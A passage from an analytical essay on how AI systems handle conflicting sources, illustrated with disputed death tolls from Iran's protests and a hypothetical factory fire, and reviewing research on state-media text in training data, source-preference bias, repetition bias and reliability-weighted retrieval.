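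Eight coordinators inside Iran collected the counts from contacts in hospitals, and used the smaller number when two reports from one hospital differed. Jamshidi argues that so few people could not have verified more than 30,000 deaths in about two weeks, but they could have collected hospital totals in that time, which is quicker than confirming each death. The bigger problem is that outsiders have not seen the records. Sky News said nobody had shown it any clinical reports.

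The numbers also look uneven. The paper reports 4.5 eye injuries for every death in Shiraz but only 0.4 in Isfahan. Shiraz's hospitals may have treated eye patients from other cities, or people in the two cities may have recorded injuries differently. In Parasta's count, almost a third of the deaths in those sixteen cities occurred in Tehran, but the official who spoke to Reuters said the Kurdish areas of the north-west had the most casualties.

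*The Guardian*'s doctors seem to be a separate group from Parasta's, though Jamshidi says it is hard to be sure. They compared the deaths they had seen with the usual numbers at their hospitals and concluded that the authorities were registering fewer than 10% of deaths. Ten times the official toll is 31,170, so a figure above 30,000 follows almost directly from that percentage. The doctors worked in only 12 of Iran's 31 provinces, and hospitals where many people died may have been more likely to supply witnesses.

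Iran Human Rights' warning that the toll could reach 25,000 also depends on an undercount in official statistics. The group had found that the government announced only about 12% of the executions the group recorded. Dividing the official toll of 3,117 by 0.12 gives about 26,000. But prison officials can conceal an execution more easily than police can conceal a shooting in a crowded street, so there is no strong reason to expect that the government counted the same percentage of these deaths.

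Other figures may just repeat earlier ones. CBS News reported 12,000 to 20,000 deaths the day after Iran International's first announcement, citing two people who were passing on what others had told them. The UK Home Office used the same range. President Trump cited 32,000 deaths a few days before the US attack on Iran, and later 42,000 without explaining the increase. An AI system should not count the Home Office's or Trump's figures as separate evidence just because they came from Western governments.

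The high figures can't all be traced to one origin, but they have far fewer origins than the number of headlines suggests. Iran International cites leaks from the state, and Parasta cites hospital staff. *Time* cites officials and *The Guardian* cites doctors, and both groups may be independent of the first two sources. Parasta and Iran International both support Pahlavi and a change of regime, which gives them a motive to publish a high toll quickly but does not show that their sources invented one. It seems fair to count the high figures as two or three weakly checked reports.

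The documented total could be far too low even if no one lied. Jamaluddine and colleagues found that the Gaza ministry's count was 41% below their estimate. If HRANA missed the same share, about 11,900 people died in Iran. Parasta's figure of 33,130 is right only if HRANA missed almost four in five deaths. That is possible for a group working from abroad during a blackout, with witnesses afraid to speak. But Iran Human Rights spent months collecting names and had published only a little over 4,200 names by September, which makes a toll above 30,000 somewhat less likely.

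### Four answers

A system that rates outlets would have trouble with this question, because Reuters, AFP, *Time* and *The Guardian* all have good reputations and reported very different numbers. One AFP article gave figures of 3,117, 6,126 and 36,500. The system would also have to rate the source of each figure, and HRANA would probably do best because it explains its method and publishes the names of most of the dead it has counted. The system's short answer would then be "The rights group HRANA has documented 7,007 deaths." That is sensible, but a user could easily mistake this minimum for the whole toll.

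A system that weighs each claim would start from the official admission, add the evidence from the name lists, and give less weight to figures that repeat one another. It might answer, "The toll is almost certainly higher than the 3,117 deaths the government admits, and probably at least 7,000. A toll above 30,000 is possible, but the evidence for it is weak." The words "probably" and "weak" depend on judgments about hidden records, so another careful system could put the probable minimum at 5,000, or the likely toll well above 10,000.

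An answer that attributes each figure would be longer: "Iran's government says 3,117 people died. HRANA, a US-based rights group, has documented 7,007 deaths, including members of the security forces. Iran International, an exile channel that favours a change of government, says more than 36,500, citing government documents. A UN inquiry that could not enter Iran says the toll may be significantly higher than the official list." Each statement is accurate, and a reader learns why the sources differ. But the answer leaves out that Iran International's own list of names covers less than a fifth of the deaths it estimates.

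A system that follows Iran's authorities would answer, "3,117 people died, including 690 terrorists." Someone who argues for local knowledge should reject that answer, because the Health Ministry sources, the doctors and the families who gave HRANA their relatives' names are local too. Local officials also disagreed with one another, and one told Reuters that 5,000 people had died.

The best short answer for a user in December 2026 would combine parts of these:

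"At least 3,117 people died, by the Iranian government's own count, and the real toll is very probably higher. Other estimates run from about 7,000, the number of deaths the rights group HRANA has documented, to more than 30,000. The evidence for the lower end is much better, because outsiders have not been able to check the hospital counts and leaked reports behind the highest figures. The estimates vary so widely because the government cut off the internet as the killing peaked and has not let UN investigators into the country. The UN inquiry found that Iranian security forces killed people on a massive scale."

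Someone who rates outlets would object that the answer opens with a figure from a government that controls its press and takes the top of its range from unpublished leaks. Someone who weighs claims would keep most of the answer but might cut "more than 30,000", since users could think every number in the range is equally likely. A supporter of attribution would remove "very probably higher" and the comparison of the evidence, and name the source of each estimate. Iran's authorities would accept 3,117 and reject everything after it, including the UN's finding about who did the killing. An Iranian doctor who had counted bodies on a ward that week might instead complain that the answer gives more weight to an organisation in the United States than to people who were there.

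## State media in training data

Suppose a year after the factory fire, a user with web search switched off asks a chatbot how many people died, and it answers "eleven". All four views on how to choose sources assume the system can identify where that number came from. A system that rates outlets needs to identify the outlet, and one that reports who says what needs a name. A system that weighs claims needs information about what the source could see and whether it copied someone. Even a system that follows local sources has to distinguish the factory workers' accounts from the emergency office's. But training adjusts a model's internal numbers without recording which pages changed them. The model might guess that "eleven" was the official count because some of those pages attributed it to officials, but it can't check them.

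The lack of source labels in training text affects some of the views more than others. Ratings and attribution can hardly be applied, because both depend on knowing the source. A system that weighs claims can still consider who would gain from a low death toll, but its starting odds come from the same unlabelled text. Deference to the authorities is affected least, because in a country with a controlled press the official account usually has the most copies.

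In May 2026, *Nature* published *State media control influences large language models*, a set of six studies by Waight, Yang and colleagues, who warn that models can "launder strategic rhetoric into seemingly objective information". Readers can see who printed a slogan in a party newspaper, but not where a chatbot got the same idea. Margaret Roberts, one of the team, has described how China's authorities flood the media with approved text. The studies trace that text from Chinese newspapers into training data and look for its effects on chatbots' answers.

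### Three million matching pages

The researchers compared two collections of state-coordinated media with the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training language models. The first collection has 530,694 articles that party and commercial newspapers printed from government scripts between 2012 and 2022. The second has 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users Xi Jinping's political thought. The researchers counted any of the roughly 189 million documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state-coordinated article. Two research assistants checked samples and judged that 86% and 95% of even the weakest matches showed copying, either between the two texts or from a common source.

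About 3.1 million pages matched, or 1.64% of the total, compared with 0.13% when the same test used Chinese Wikipedia articles. Among pages that mentioned particular leaders or institutions, between 3% and 24% matched, while pages about football and the weather stayed close to the overall rate. So a good part of a model's training text on some political subjects overlaps with these scripts.

Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company, a machinery maker and a publisher of online fiction. The top site, which belongs to the Communist Party's Beijing committee, supplied only 4,059 matches. Most matching pages weren't full reprints, and many mixed several kinds of content. The team thinks the spread of standard official phrases across the Chinese internet explains more of the matches than newspapers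 printing whole scripts does.

This is good evidence that state-coordinated language is common in public training data, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the team looked for traces of this language in the models. It chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages, then gave five commercial models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases nearly word for word, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases.

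The official slogans were harder to guess than ordinary phrases, so predictability doesn't explain why the models could complete them. The team counted how many different ways each opening continued in a sample of web pages. About 44% of the ordinary phrases had only one ending, compared with 6% of the official ones. The models had almost certainly met this text in training. But memorisation doesn't show that the text affected their answers, because a model can complete a slogan without endorsing it, just as a historian can.

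### Retraining a small model

To test for an effect, Waight and colleagues trained copies of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta originally trained on very little Chinese, on three kinds of Chinese text. One copy got scripted news, and another got unscripted news from the same state-controlled press, matched by topic, year and length. The third got ordinary web pages, from which the team had removed anything resembling state-coordinated text. The team then gave every copy the same English-language training in answering questions. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each copy's answers to 144 questions about China were more favourable to the country than those of a Llama 2 without the extra Chinese text.

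After only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the answers in Chinese were more favourable almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but by less. The answers to one question after 64,000 examples show the differences.

| Extra training | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government |
| Ordinary web pages | Yes, and the Communist Party leads the government |
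| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, the system is a hybrid |
| Scripted news | No, China is a democracy |

The comparison between scripted and unscripted news is the most useful part of the six studies. Both copies of the model were trained on Chinese newspaper articles on similar subjects from the same years, so the comparison shows that the scripts have an effect beyond that of Chinese news in general. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those that share written characters with mainland Chinese, such as Japanese, and more weakly in English.

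A referee for *Nature* objected that scripted text is a small fraction of the vast and varied data used to train commercial models. The team replied that the fraction is not so small on sensitive subjects, but agreed that the experiment is only suggestive. It probably exaggerates the effect in one respect, because Llama 2 was trained on the scripted articles late, and models tend to retain recent material better. Translating the question-answering training data into Chinese also weakened the effect. The 80% is therefore best read as evidence that scripted text can shift a model's answers, not as an estimate of how far it has shifted ChatGPT's.

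### The same question in two languages

A model draws most heavily on Chinese text when someone asks it a question in Chinese. If state-coordinated text has affected commercial models, their answers about China's government should therefore be more favourable in Chinese than in English. The team put 70 questions about China to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers so that both answers in each pair were in the same language. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which answer was which, picked the one from the Chinese question as more favourable 75.3% of the time. On 191 questions about other subjects, they picked it 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance and suggests that the Chinese answers weren't simply more positive about everything.

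Bigger models did not do better. In a larger test judged by a model, the Chinese answer was more favourable in 68.8% of cases for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, and in 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. Several models also described Russia and North Korea more favourably in Chinese, which would make sense if they had learned from Chinese coverage of friendly governments.

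Questions written by researchers can be unrealistic and skew the results, so the team repeated the test with questions from real people and found the same pattern. It used 822 prompts that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had agreed to share, and another 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. WildChat's users may not be typical, and the team estimates that only 1.7% of its Chinese conversations begin with Chinese politics. But of the 98 political prompts that the researchers read closely, nearly half asked for a piece of writing, such as a school essay or a work document. In those cases, an official phrase could be separated from its source when the model learns it and again when a student hands in the essay.

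### Press freedom in 37 countries

China might be a special case, so the team extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. Turkmen text on the web, for instance, comes largely from people under Turkmenistan's government, while Spanish text comes from many countries with very different newspapers. The researchers asked four models about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in both the national language and English. The less press freedom a country had on Reporters Without Borders' index, the more the answers in its national language favoured the government compared with the answers in English. For the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or slightly harsher in the national language.

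These models date from 2024 or earlier, so Waight and colleagues repeated three of the studies on the models available in 2026. Across 38 countries, answers in the national language favoured the government more where the press was less free, and the correlation with press freedom was strong (−0.89). Every newer model still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed far more of the state-coordinated phrases. Larger models memorise more of everything, so that increase alone doesn't show that state influence is growing, but it does mean that two years of development had not removed the problem. The same team used the same method, so the replication would repeat any flaw in the original design.

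Less free countries differ from freer ones in many other ways, including how much their people write online. A model may also write blander, politer answers in a language it has seen little of, and a judge could mistake that for sympathy with the government. To test for this, the team asked about the United States and China in the same national languages. If blandness were the cause, those answers should have become more favourable too. For the most part they didn't, although the languages of less free countries did show some extra favour towards China. The pattern also held with other measures of media freedom and when Spanish replaced English as the comparison language. It mostly held with Chinese as the comparison language, with one model as an exception. The pattern was much weaker for questions about individual leaders, especially in the Claude models, which tended to avoid judging politicians.

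These checks rule out several simple explanations, but the result is still a correlation. Only six of the 37 countries were in the index's worst category, and nobody can test how the models would answer if Turkmenistan had had a free press. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* acknowledges that none of its studies could prove the claim alone, but argues that together they make a compelling case. That argument is reasonable because each of the other explanations is hard to reconcile with at least one of the studies. For example, easily guessed slogans can't explain the retraining result, and even if the retraining experiment exaggerated the effect, that wouldn't explain the correlation across the 37 countries.

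### What ordinary people write

Another explanation, and the hardest to rule out, is that many people in these countries approve of their governments and say so online. A model that describes China's leaders more favourably in Chinese would then be reflecting the views of the people who wrote its training text fairly accurately. The Llama experiment gives this some support, because even ordinary web pages made the answers somewhat more favourable.

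Waight and colleagues reply that scripted news had a larger effect than other Chinese text. This shows that the scripts matter, but not how much of the gap in commercial models they cause. Censorship makes the two influences even harder to separate, because censors can delete critics' posts while leaving up posts from people who approve of the government. A training collection can therefore contain millions of sincere posts and still misrepresent what people think.

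For a question about the factory fire, though, it hardly matters whether the writers were sincere. Someone in another province who trusts the government knows no more than anyone else about how many people died. Sincere approval is evidence about public opinion, and a system should not let it influence its estimate of a death toll.

The referee also thought the main result unsurprising, since everyone knows that models reflect their training text. The team answered that two things could have cancelled the effect: models share most of their parameters across languages, and American companies then train them towards values that probably don't favour authoritarian governments. The studies show that neither did, although they can't show how much larger the effect would have been without that later training.

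### Favourable and false

The judges in these comparisons chose the answer that reflected better on a country and did not have to decide which answer was true. The more favorable answer can also be the more accurate one, for instance if the English answer was too harsh. The percentages measure how often one answer was more favorable, not by how much, so a model that added one polite adjective every time would score 100%.

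A model can also lean towards a government and still reject its false claims. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia.

*Do language models favor their home countries?* offers some evidence on how tone and error are connected. Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o and DeepSeek to hold an opinion of a world leader, from very unfavourable to very favourable, and then asked how far they agreed with statements about that leader. The more favourable the assigned opinion, the more both models agreed with flattering statements, such as that Volodymyr Zelenskyy was personally leading combat missions. GPT-4o's agreement with attacks changed much less, and DeepSeek rejected attacks on Xi Jinping and Emmanuel Macron whatever opinion it had been given.

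If this holds more widely, flattering falsehoods get past a model's safeguards more easily than insulting ones, and a controlled press prints a lot of flattery about its own leaders. But the test had only one flattering and one hostile statement for each leader, and some of them were partly opinion. Telling a model to admire someone is also different from training it on a decade of admiring newspapers. It is therefore plausible that favourable coverage in training data could lead a model to give a wrong death toll, but the evidence is weak.

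The same study tested whether models are biased towards the countries where they were developed. In March 2025 the researchers asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek, the French model Mistral and Elon Musk's Grok to rate six leaders on several issues. DeepSeek rated Xi and Vladimir Putin higher than the other models did, which fits a home bias. But it consistently rated Macron above Xi, scored Xi slightly below neutral on human rights, and gave Taiwan and Japan the highest ratings of the countries and regions it assessed. Mistral rated Macron no more favourably than the other models did. Grok rated Zelenskyy very favourably, although Musk had been criticising him in public.

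A developer's nationality therefore doesn't reliably predict all of a model's opinions. Chang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek got its view of Western leaders from its training text, much of which was in English. Its ratings of Xi and China rose when the questions were in Chinese, as one would expect from the *Nature* studies. Deliberate restrictions also play a part, since DeepSeek ended one answer about Xi with a pledge of loyalty after describing the topic as "highly sensitive" in its reasoning.

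### American defaults

English-language text has its own dominant institutions. The flyingpenguin blog post *State media control influences LLMs just look at George Washington* argues that the criteria in the *Nature* paper fit patriotic American history as well as they fit Chinese propaganda. The post includes no measurements, but the paper's supplement contains some evidence for a version of this objection.

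Waight and colleagues asked three models, in the main languages of 59 countries, at what age children should receive each dose of various vaccines. The models gave the American schedule between 65% and 78% of the time, partly because many countries recommend the same ages as the United States. Where a country's schedule differed, the models still gave the American age in 51% to 69% of cases. They were more likely to get the local schedule right when nearly all of a language's speakers lived in one country.

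A parent who writes in a language spoken almost only in one country probably wants that country's schedule, though the American answer was not strictly wrong, since the questions didn't name a country. This happened without American health agencies censoring anyone. Their schedule was widely published, and the models gave it to people it wasn't meant for. Removing every page of Chinese state media from the training data would leave this kind of deference in place, and might strengthen it.

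### Filtering the text

Developers have to fix most of this before or during training. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that it is hard to remove a particular influence after training without damaging the model. They did not test any remedies, so the argument for each one relies mainly on their findings about the text.

The simplest option is to block state-run sites. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by a group that tracks disinformation, suggests a regularly updated list of sites tied to hostile states, which AI systems would exclude. Such a list could work fairly well for retrieval, where every page comes with an address, but it would do little for training data. If a developer had dropped every known Chinese government and news site from CulturaX, about 2.7 million of the 3.1 million matching pages would have remained, including the biotech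 company's.

A developer could instead remove pages by their wording, which is how the researchers identified them. This would catch far more, but it requires a large collection of known scripts. Such a collection took years to build for China and doesn't exist for most countries. Filtering by wording would also delete pages that quote a script in order to criticise it. And a model needs some official text, because it can't explain or rebut a government position that is missing from its training data, and because official admissions are among the best evidence that a controlled press produces.

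If 500 pages repeat one state media script, it is probably better for the developer to keep a few of them than to delete them all. Similarly, a system that weighs claims would count the 500 pages as a single report. Developers already remove exact duplicates, so the extra work would be finding partial ones. Applying this to all text, including Western agency copy, would have few drawbacks and would not require anyone to decide which governments are propagandists.

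Filters cannot restore what censors deleted, so developers also need more text from exile media, archives of removed posts and independent newspapers. Many of those newspapers charge readers or, like *The New York Times*, have sued AI companies for using their work, while state outlets often publish everything free. Paying for independent reporting in smaller languages may therefore do more good than another blocklist. Such payments would matter even more if governments began writing for AI models on purpose. The team thinks the influence so far has been largely unintentional, but its results give governments a reason to try to influence models deliberately.

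### Keeping the source, and asking twice

Developers could also record where each piece of training text came from. They could put the outlet's name and the date at the start of every page, so that the model learned a state agency's death toll together with the agency's name. A web address alone would often mislead, since a machinery maker's website may repeat slogans written by the party. The record would have to trace each passage to its earliest known publication, which is possible for a scripted article but much harder for a stock phrase. Even with a good record, the model might not name the right source after training.

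Publishing such records would let outsiders repeat the CulturaX study on commercial data. Chang and colleagues recommend that companies regularly disclose their training data and test their models in several languages. Companies have commercial and legal reasons not to disclose the data, but testing is inexpensive, and anyone with access to a model can do it.

A system could run the language test itself by answering a question in both the user's language and English before it replies. Waight and colleagues point out that a company could also hide the gap by quietly translating every question into English, which would leave the influence in place. Everyone would then get the English-language answer, including the American vaccine schedule. If a system's answers disagree, it should therefore look for named sources without assuming that either language is right.

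Agreement between languages proves much less, because both answers come from the same model and the Llama experiment showed that Chinese scripts can affect answers in English too. When the *Nature* team compared nine models from 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages, and its English answers contained party phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". A user who compared its Chinese and English answers might have been falsely reassured by their similarity.

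## What models do when retrieved sources conflict

When a system searches the web, the pages it fetches come with their sources' names, which training text often lacks. On the morning after the factory fire, the reports of eleven and forty-three deaths would each carry an outlet's name. The four views disagree about how much a model can do with those names. Weighing each claim is the hardest task for a model, so a developer who doubts that models can do it has a practical reason to give them a simpler one, such as following a list of scores, naming every source or repeating the official figure.

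Naming every source isn't trivial either, because the model has to notice the disagreement and then mention it. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) studies models that receive two contradictory documents and answer from one without mentioning the other. A user might then see the figure eleven without learning that the other document gave forty-three.

### A default ranking of sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether a source's name alone changes which of two accounts a model accepts. They used 13 open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. The questions concerned invented people, buildings and organisations, so the models could not know the answers from training. The researchers made 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables by changing one detail at a time, such as a person's nationality. They also invented the sources: government agencies,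 local newspapers, named individuals and social media accounts such as @GrantedMortal7505.

Suppose two tables give different nationalities for a woman, Sarah Kim. With no sources named, a model gives the first table's answer a probability of 50%. The researchers then attribute the first table to a civil registry and the second to a private individual, and the probability rises to 62%. The difference, 12 percentage points, is the model's source preference for the registry on this pair. Subtracting the starting probability removes any tendency to favour one of the answers for other reasons. The researchers also showed each pair in both orders, because many models favour a table for its position.

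Overall, the models favoured governments over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both governments and newspapers above the other two. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations, accounts with more followers, and any named source over an unnamed one. Adding a "Can't be answered" option changed little. Most models rarely chose it, even though the tables gave no way to tell which answer was right.

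This ranking is sensible for the questions in the study. A civil registry should know a person's nationality and has little reason to lie about it. But an emergency office counting the dead in a factory that its own government inspected may have a reason to lie. For the fire, the ranking would put the office first, the exile channel second, and the hospital worker and the relatives last. It would also favour Washington's count of the civilians killed by American drones over the much higher count that journalists in London compiled. This default defers to whichever government is speaking, so it can produce both errors that a developer should worry about.

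Schuster and colleagues do not recommend the ranking. They acknowledge that institutions can be captured, and that marginalised people are sometimes more credible than the institution that contradicts them. Because their experiment used only invented sources and English text, it can't show that models would rely on a particular real ministry. Models are trained on a lot of text about real governments and may rely on some of them less. The researchers cite a 1951 study in which Americans found an individual, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, because they knew which newspaper it was.

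### Two copies against one better source

The same study set a government agency's table against a conflicting claim from social media, and presented the social media side in three ways. Although the models favoured institutions, they stopped resisting a rumour from an anonymous account when it appeared twice.

| Support for the social media claim | Average change in preference | Side the models then favoured |
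|---|---|---|
| One account's table, shown twice | 30.0 points | Social media |
| Two accounts' tables, shown separately | 33.9 points | Social media |
| One table that names both accounts | 6.2 points | Government |

Two accounts support the claim in both of the last two rows, but the effect was more than five times as large when their text appeared twice. Showing one account's table a second time adds no evidence, yet it had almost as much influence as adding a second account. The models therefore showed repetition bias, responding mostly to how many times they saw the text and hardly at all to how many people were behind it.

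A search about the factory fire may return five newspapers' copies of the agency's text and one page from the exile channel. The models' biases towards government sources and repeated claims would both favour the agency's figure of "eleven". Removing the agency's name would not solve this, because most of the models also favoured a repeated table with no source over a table that appeared once with a named source.

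The researchers told the models to identify and assess the sources behind each answer, and added that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". These instructions weakened the repetition bias, but in most cases did not restore the original ranking.

Further training worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models in the study, to answer questions with a duplicated table much as the unchanged model answered them when each table appeared once. The training examples named only newspapers and individuals, but the effect carried over to government agencies and social media accounts. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, the training cut repetition bias by 79.2% (from 45.9 points to 9.6) in conflicts between a government agency and an unnamed source, and by 78.3% in conflicts between a government agency and a social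 media account. The model also kept at least 72.5% of its original preferences.

The training teaches a model to keep whatever source ranking it already had, which is a drawback in a country with a controlled press. Gemma's preference for government over social media even rose, from 3.4 points to 9.1. A model trained this way might ignore the fifth copy of the agency's report and still favor the emergency office's account because it comes from a government source. The simpler remedy is to remove duplicates before they reach the model. Schuster and colleagues say this would have worked in their experiment but is harder with real articles, which are seldom exact copies.

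### The same story under another name

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) used the names of real outlets in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* They gave 12 models from six developers pairs of news stories with equivalent content, labelled each story with an outlet, and asked which one better met journalistic standards. They rotated the labels and the order, so only an outlet's name could explain a consistent preference for it.

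The larger models generally had strong source preferences, and their rankings of outlets were similar. Khan and colleagues suggest that this is because the models learned from much of the same web text. If so, a developer who checks one model's choice of source against another's gets little independent confirmation.

One of their experiments compared 20 outlets each from the United States, Europe and China. The Chinese group included Xinhua, *People's Daily* and *Global Times*, but also *Caixin*, a business magazine known for its investigations. The study charts each outlet's rank for each model, but gives no overall figure comparing the Chinese outlets with the American and European ones. A low average for the Chinese group would be hard to interpret, because much of the group is state media and some distrust of it is reasonable. A better test for national prejudice would compare *Caixin*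 with a European business paper of similar quality, or Xinhua with a state-controlled agency in a country friendly to Washington.

The experiment does show how much the outlets' names mattered. If they had made no difference, every outlet would have won about half its comparisons. The outlets' win rates had a standard deviation of 19 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 14 points for GPT-4.1 Mini. It was about 15 points for one version of Llama 3.1, but only 0.6 for another version trained by DeepSeek. Both were built from the same starting model, so later training must have caused the difference. A model that always picked the first story would also produce the low figure, so it isn't necessarily a sign of fairness.

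Models can weigh a source differently depending on the subject. When choosing papers for a seminar, they picked the one labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if the papers were about medicine, but 19% of the time if they were about computer vision. The effect was weaker for news outlets, perhaps because most of them cover many subjects. This is a problem when judging state media, whose reliability varies so much by subject.

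The form of a source's name also affects which source a model prefers. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% of the time under its handle on X. Models could similarly give too little weight to an exile newsroom that publishes mainly through a social media account, or too much to a site whose name resembles a famous outlet's.

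In a more realistic test, the researchers gave the models three published articles on each of 3,855 news events, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning American outlet. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models chose. Telling the models to ignore their preconceptions about outlets had little effect, and sometimes increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist ones.

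A developer can't find these preferences just by asking a model which sources it trusts. Khan and colleagues found wide variation in how well models' choices between stories matched their stated rankings of outlets. Schuster and colleagues found that a model's stated preference was the opposite of the one it had shown in 38 of 195 such comparisons.

### How newer models use a track record

The largest model in Schuster and colleagues' study has 72 billion parameters, and neither study let models reason at length before choosing. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tests more recent models, including GPT-6 Sol. Its 500 scenarios involve observers who disagree, for example about where an object is. The model learns how often each observer's earlier reports proved correct and chooses whom to believe. The researchers swap the two track records to see whether the model's choice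 changes. In other scenarios, they vary whether the reports rest on independent evidence or come from one original observation.

| Model | Recognised the better record | Change in choices when the records were swapped | Change in choices when evidence was independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 0.7 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points | 26.9 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points | 18.3 points |
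| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points | 55.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points | 70.2 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points | 0.4 points |

All six models could identify which observer had the better record, but they differed widely in how they used that information. GPT-6 Sol changed sides every time, as a model that relied strictly on ratings would. GPT-5.4 mostly ignored the records and responded to independent evidence, which is closer to weighing each claim. Qwen3.8-27B ignored both. GPT-6 Sol's low score for independence may only mean that the records had already determined its choice.

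These disputes had no right answer, so the researchers could not mark any choice as a mistake. But two users who gave the same conflicting reports to different chatbots could get different death tolls. Always following the source with the better record would also be risky when one source is a state broadcaster, unless the model had the broadcaster's record on death tolls alone. The differences between models largely disappeared when a scenario included trusted verification, and all six models then chose correctly at least 96.8% of the time. They would probably also follow a credible court that found thirty-eight people had died, if they could find its ruling.

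Zhang and colleagues also changed how some models used track records. They gave three Qwen models a structured summary of the evidence, then added a principle for weighting it. Adding the principle raised the influence of track records by 39 and 47 points in the two larger models, but had no comparable effect in the smallest. These results are more encouraging than those from telling models to ignore repetition or outlets' names. Applying a rule to facts it has been given may be easier for a model than disregarding something.

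A source can also gain influence by looking rigorous. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace discussion in which four sources offered different estimates. One source backed its estimate with a plausible method and an impossible statistic, such as a margin of error far too narrow for the number of people surveyed. Claude Opus 4.5 identified the flaw every time it reviewed the claim alone. When it had to combine all four sources, its answer moved 67% of the way from the other sources' average to the flawed estimate, compared with 68% when the statistics were valid. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that "something seems off" but still gave the source significant weight.

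Pradhan and Goley then told the models exactly which checks to make, and concluded that this produced blanket scepticism, because it tended to reduce trust in valid statistics too. That conclusion seems slightly too strong for GPT-5.4, whose reliance on the source fell by 22 points when the statistics were impossible and by only 4 when they were valid. But nobody can write such a checklist without knowing in advance what is wrong. For Iran's death toll, a model might trust the unverified figure of 30,304 too much because it is exact and comes with a method, though an official toll of 3,117 looks equally exact.

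A user may also be a witness, such as someone who lives near the factory and tells a chatbot that the night shift was much larger than the newspapers reported. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) found that models tend to treat a claim in a document as more authoritative than the same claim from the user. The main results come from mathematics and common-sense questions, where a user has no special access to the answer. If the tendency extends to news, a chatbot would give the neighbour's account less weight than a report from a newspaper that had never sent anyone there. A stranger could pretend to live nearby, so the system should treat the statement as unverified testimony rather than accept it outright or dismiss it.

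### Estimating reliability before the model answers

Developers can take some of this judgment away from the model by estimating how reliable each source is before it writes an answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park et al., 2024) describes a system, RA-RAG, that does this by checking sources against one another. RA-RAG answers a set of test questions separately from each source's documents. It discards answers that the documents don't support and groups those that mean the same thing. All sources start with equal votes, and the answer with the most votes wins. The system then scores each source by how often it agreed with the winners, gives higher-scoring sources heavier votes, and repeats the process until the scores settle.

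RA-RAG searches sources from most to least reliable until it finds four with relevant information, then takes a weighted vote among them. In one example, two sources said that a television series would return in November 2018 and a third said November 2017. The system had estimated that the first two were right about 26% and 32% of the time and the third 89%, so it correctly chose 2017. In simulations with nine sources, a plain majority vote performed badly once more than four of them were mostly wrong, while RA-RAG still performed well.

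Hwang and colleagues also tried the scoring method on two politicians and an X account that shares breaking news, using Google News to check their claims. The method estimated that one politician was right 17.5% of the time (the true figure was 16.5%), the other 53.9% (60.6%), and the X account 66% (73.8%). Its verdicts on individual claims were less accurate for the X account than for the politicians, because there was less coverage to check recent posts against. Claims about a fire the night before in a closed province would be even harder to check.

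RA-RAG has no step for detecting copies, so a controlled press could defeat it. Suppose three newspapers print everything the state agency sends, and two independent outlets do their own reporting. On ten test questions, all five agree about six, while the newspapers repeat an official falsehood on the other four. The newspapers are in the majority on all ten, so the system scores them at 100% and the independent outlets at 60%. Under RA-RAG's formula, each newspaper's vote then counts as 4 and each independent outlet's as 2. The falsehoods win the next round by 12 to 4, and the scores stop changing. *CrEst* (2025), which estimates each document's credibility from its agreement with the others, seems to have the same weakness.

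Another approach is to label each document's credibility and train the model to use the labels. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, rated documents as high, medium or low in credibility. They had GPT-3.5 explain the correct answers with reference to these ratings, and trained three small models on about 15,000 examples. To test the models on misinformation, they took 480 questions from news quizzes and mixed genuine articles with fakes written by other language models.

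When three-quarters of the articles were fake, an ordinary Mistral model with 7 billion parameters answered 20% of the questions correctly. Adding credibility labels to the articles raised this to 32%, and training a Mistral model to use the labels raised it to 61%. Adding labels without this training lowered the score of the much larger Llama 2 70B from 43% to 28%. A developer who attaches outlet ratings to search results therefore can't assume the model will use them well.

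In this test the labels were always right about the source because the researchers knew which articles were fake. For a real fire, someone would have to decide how to label the state agency. The scheme also gives each document the lowest of its ratings, so an official admission from a distrusted ministry would get a low label, although it may be the best evidence available. But Pan and colleagues found that keeping low-rated documents, with their labels, worked better than discarding them, which is a reason to keep the ministry's statement even if its label is low.

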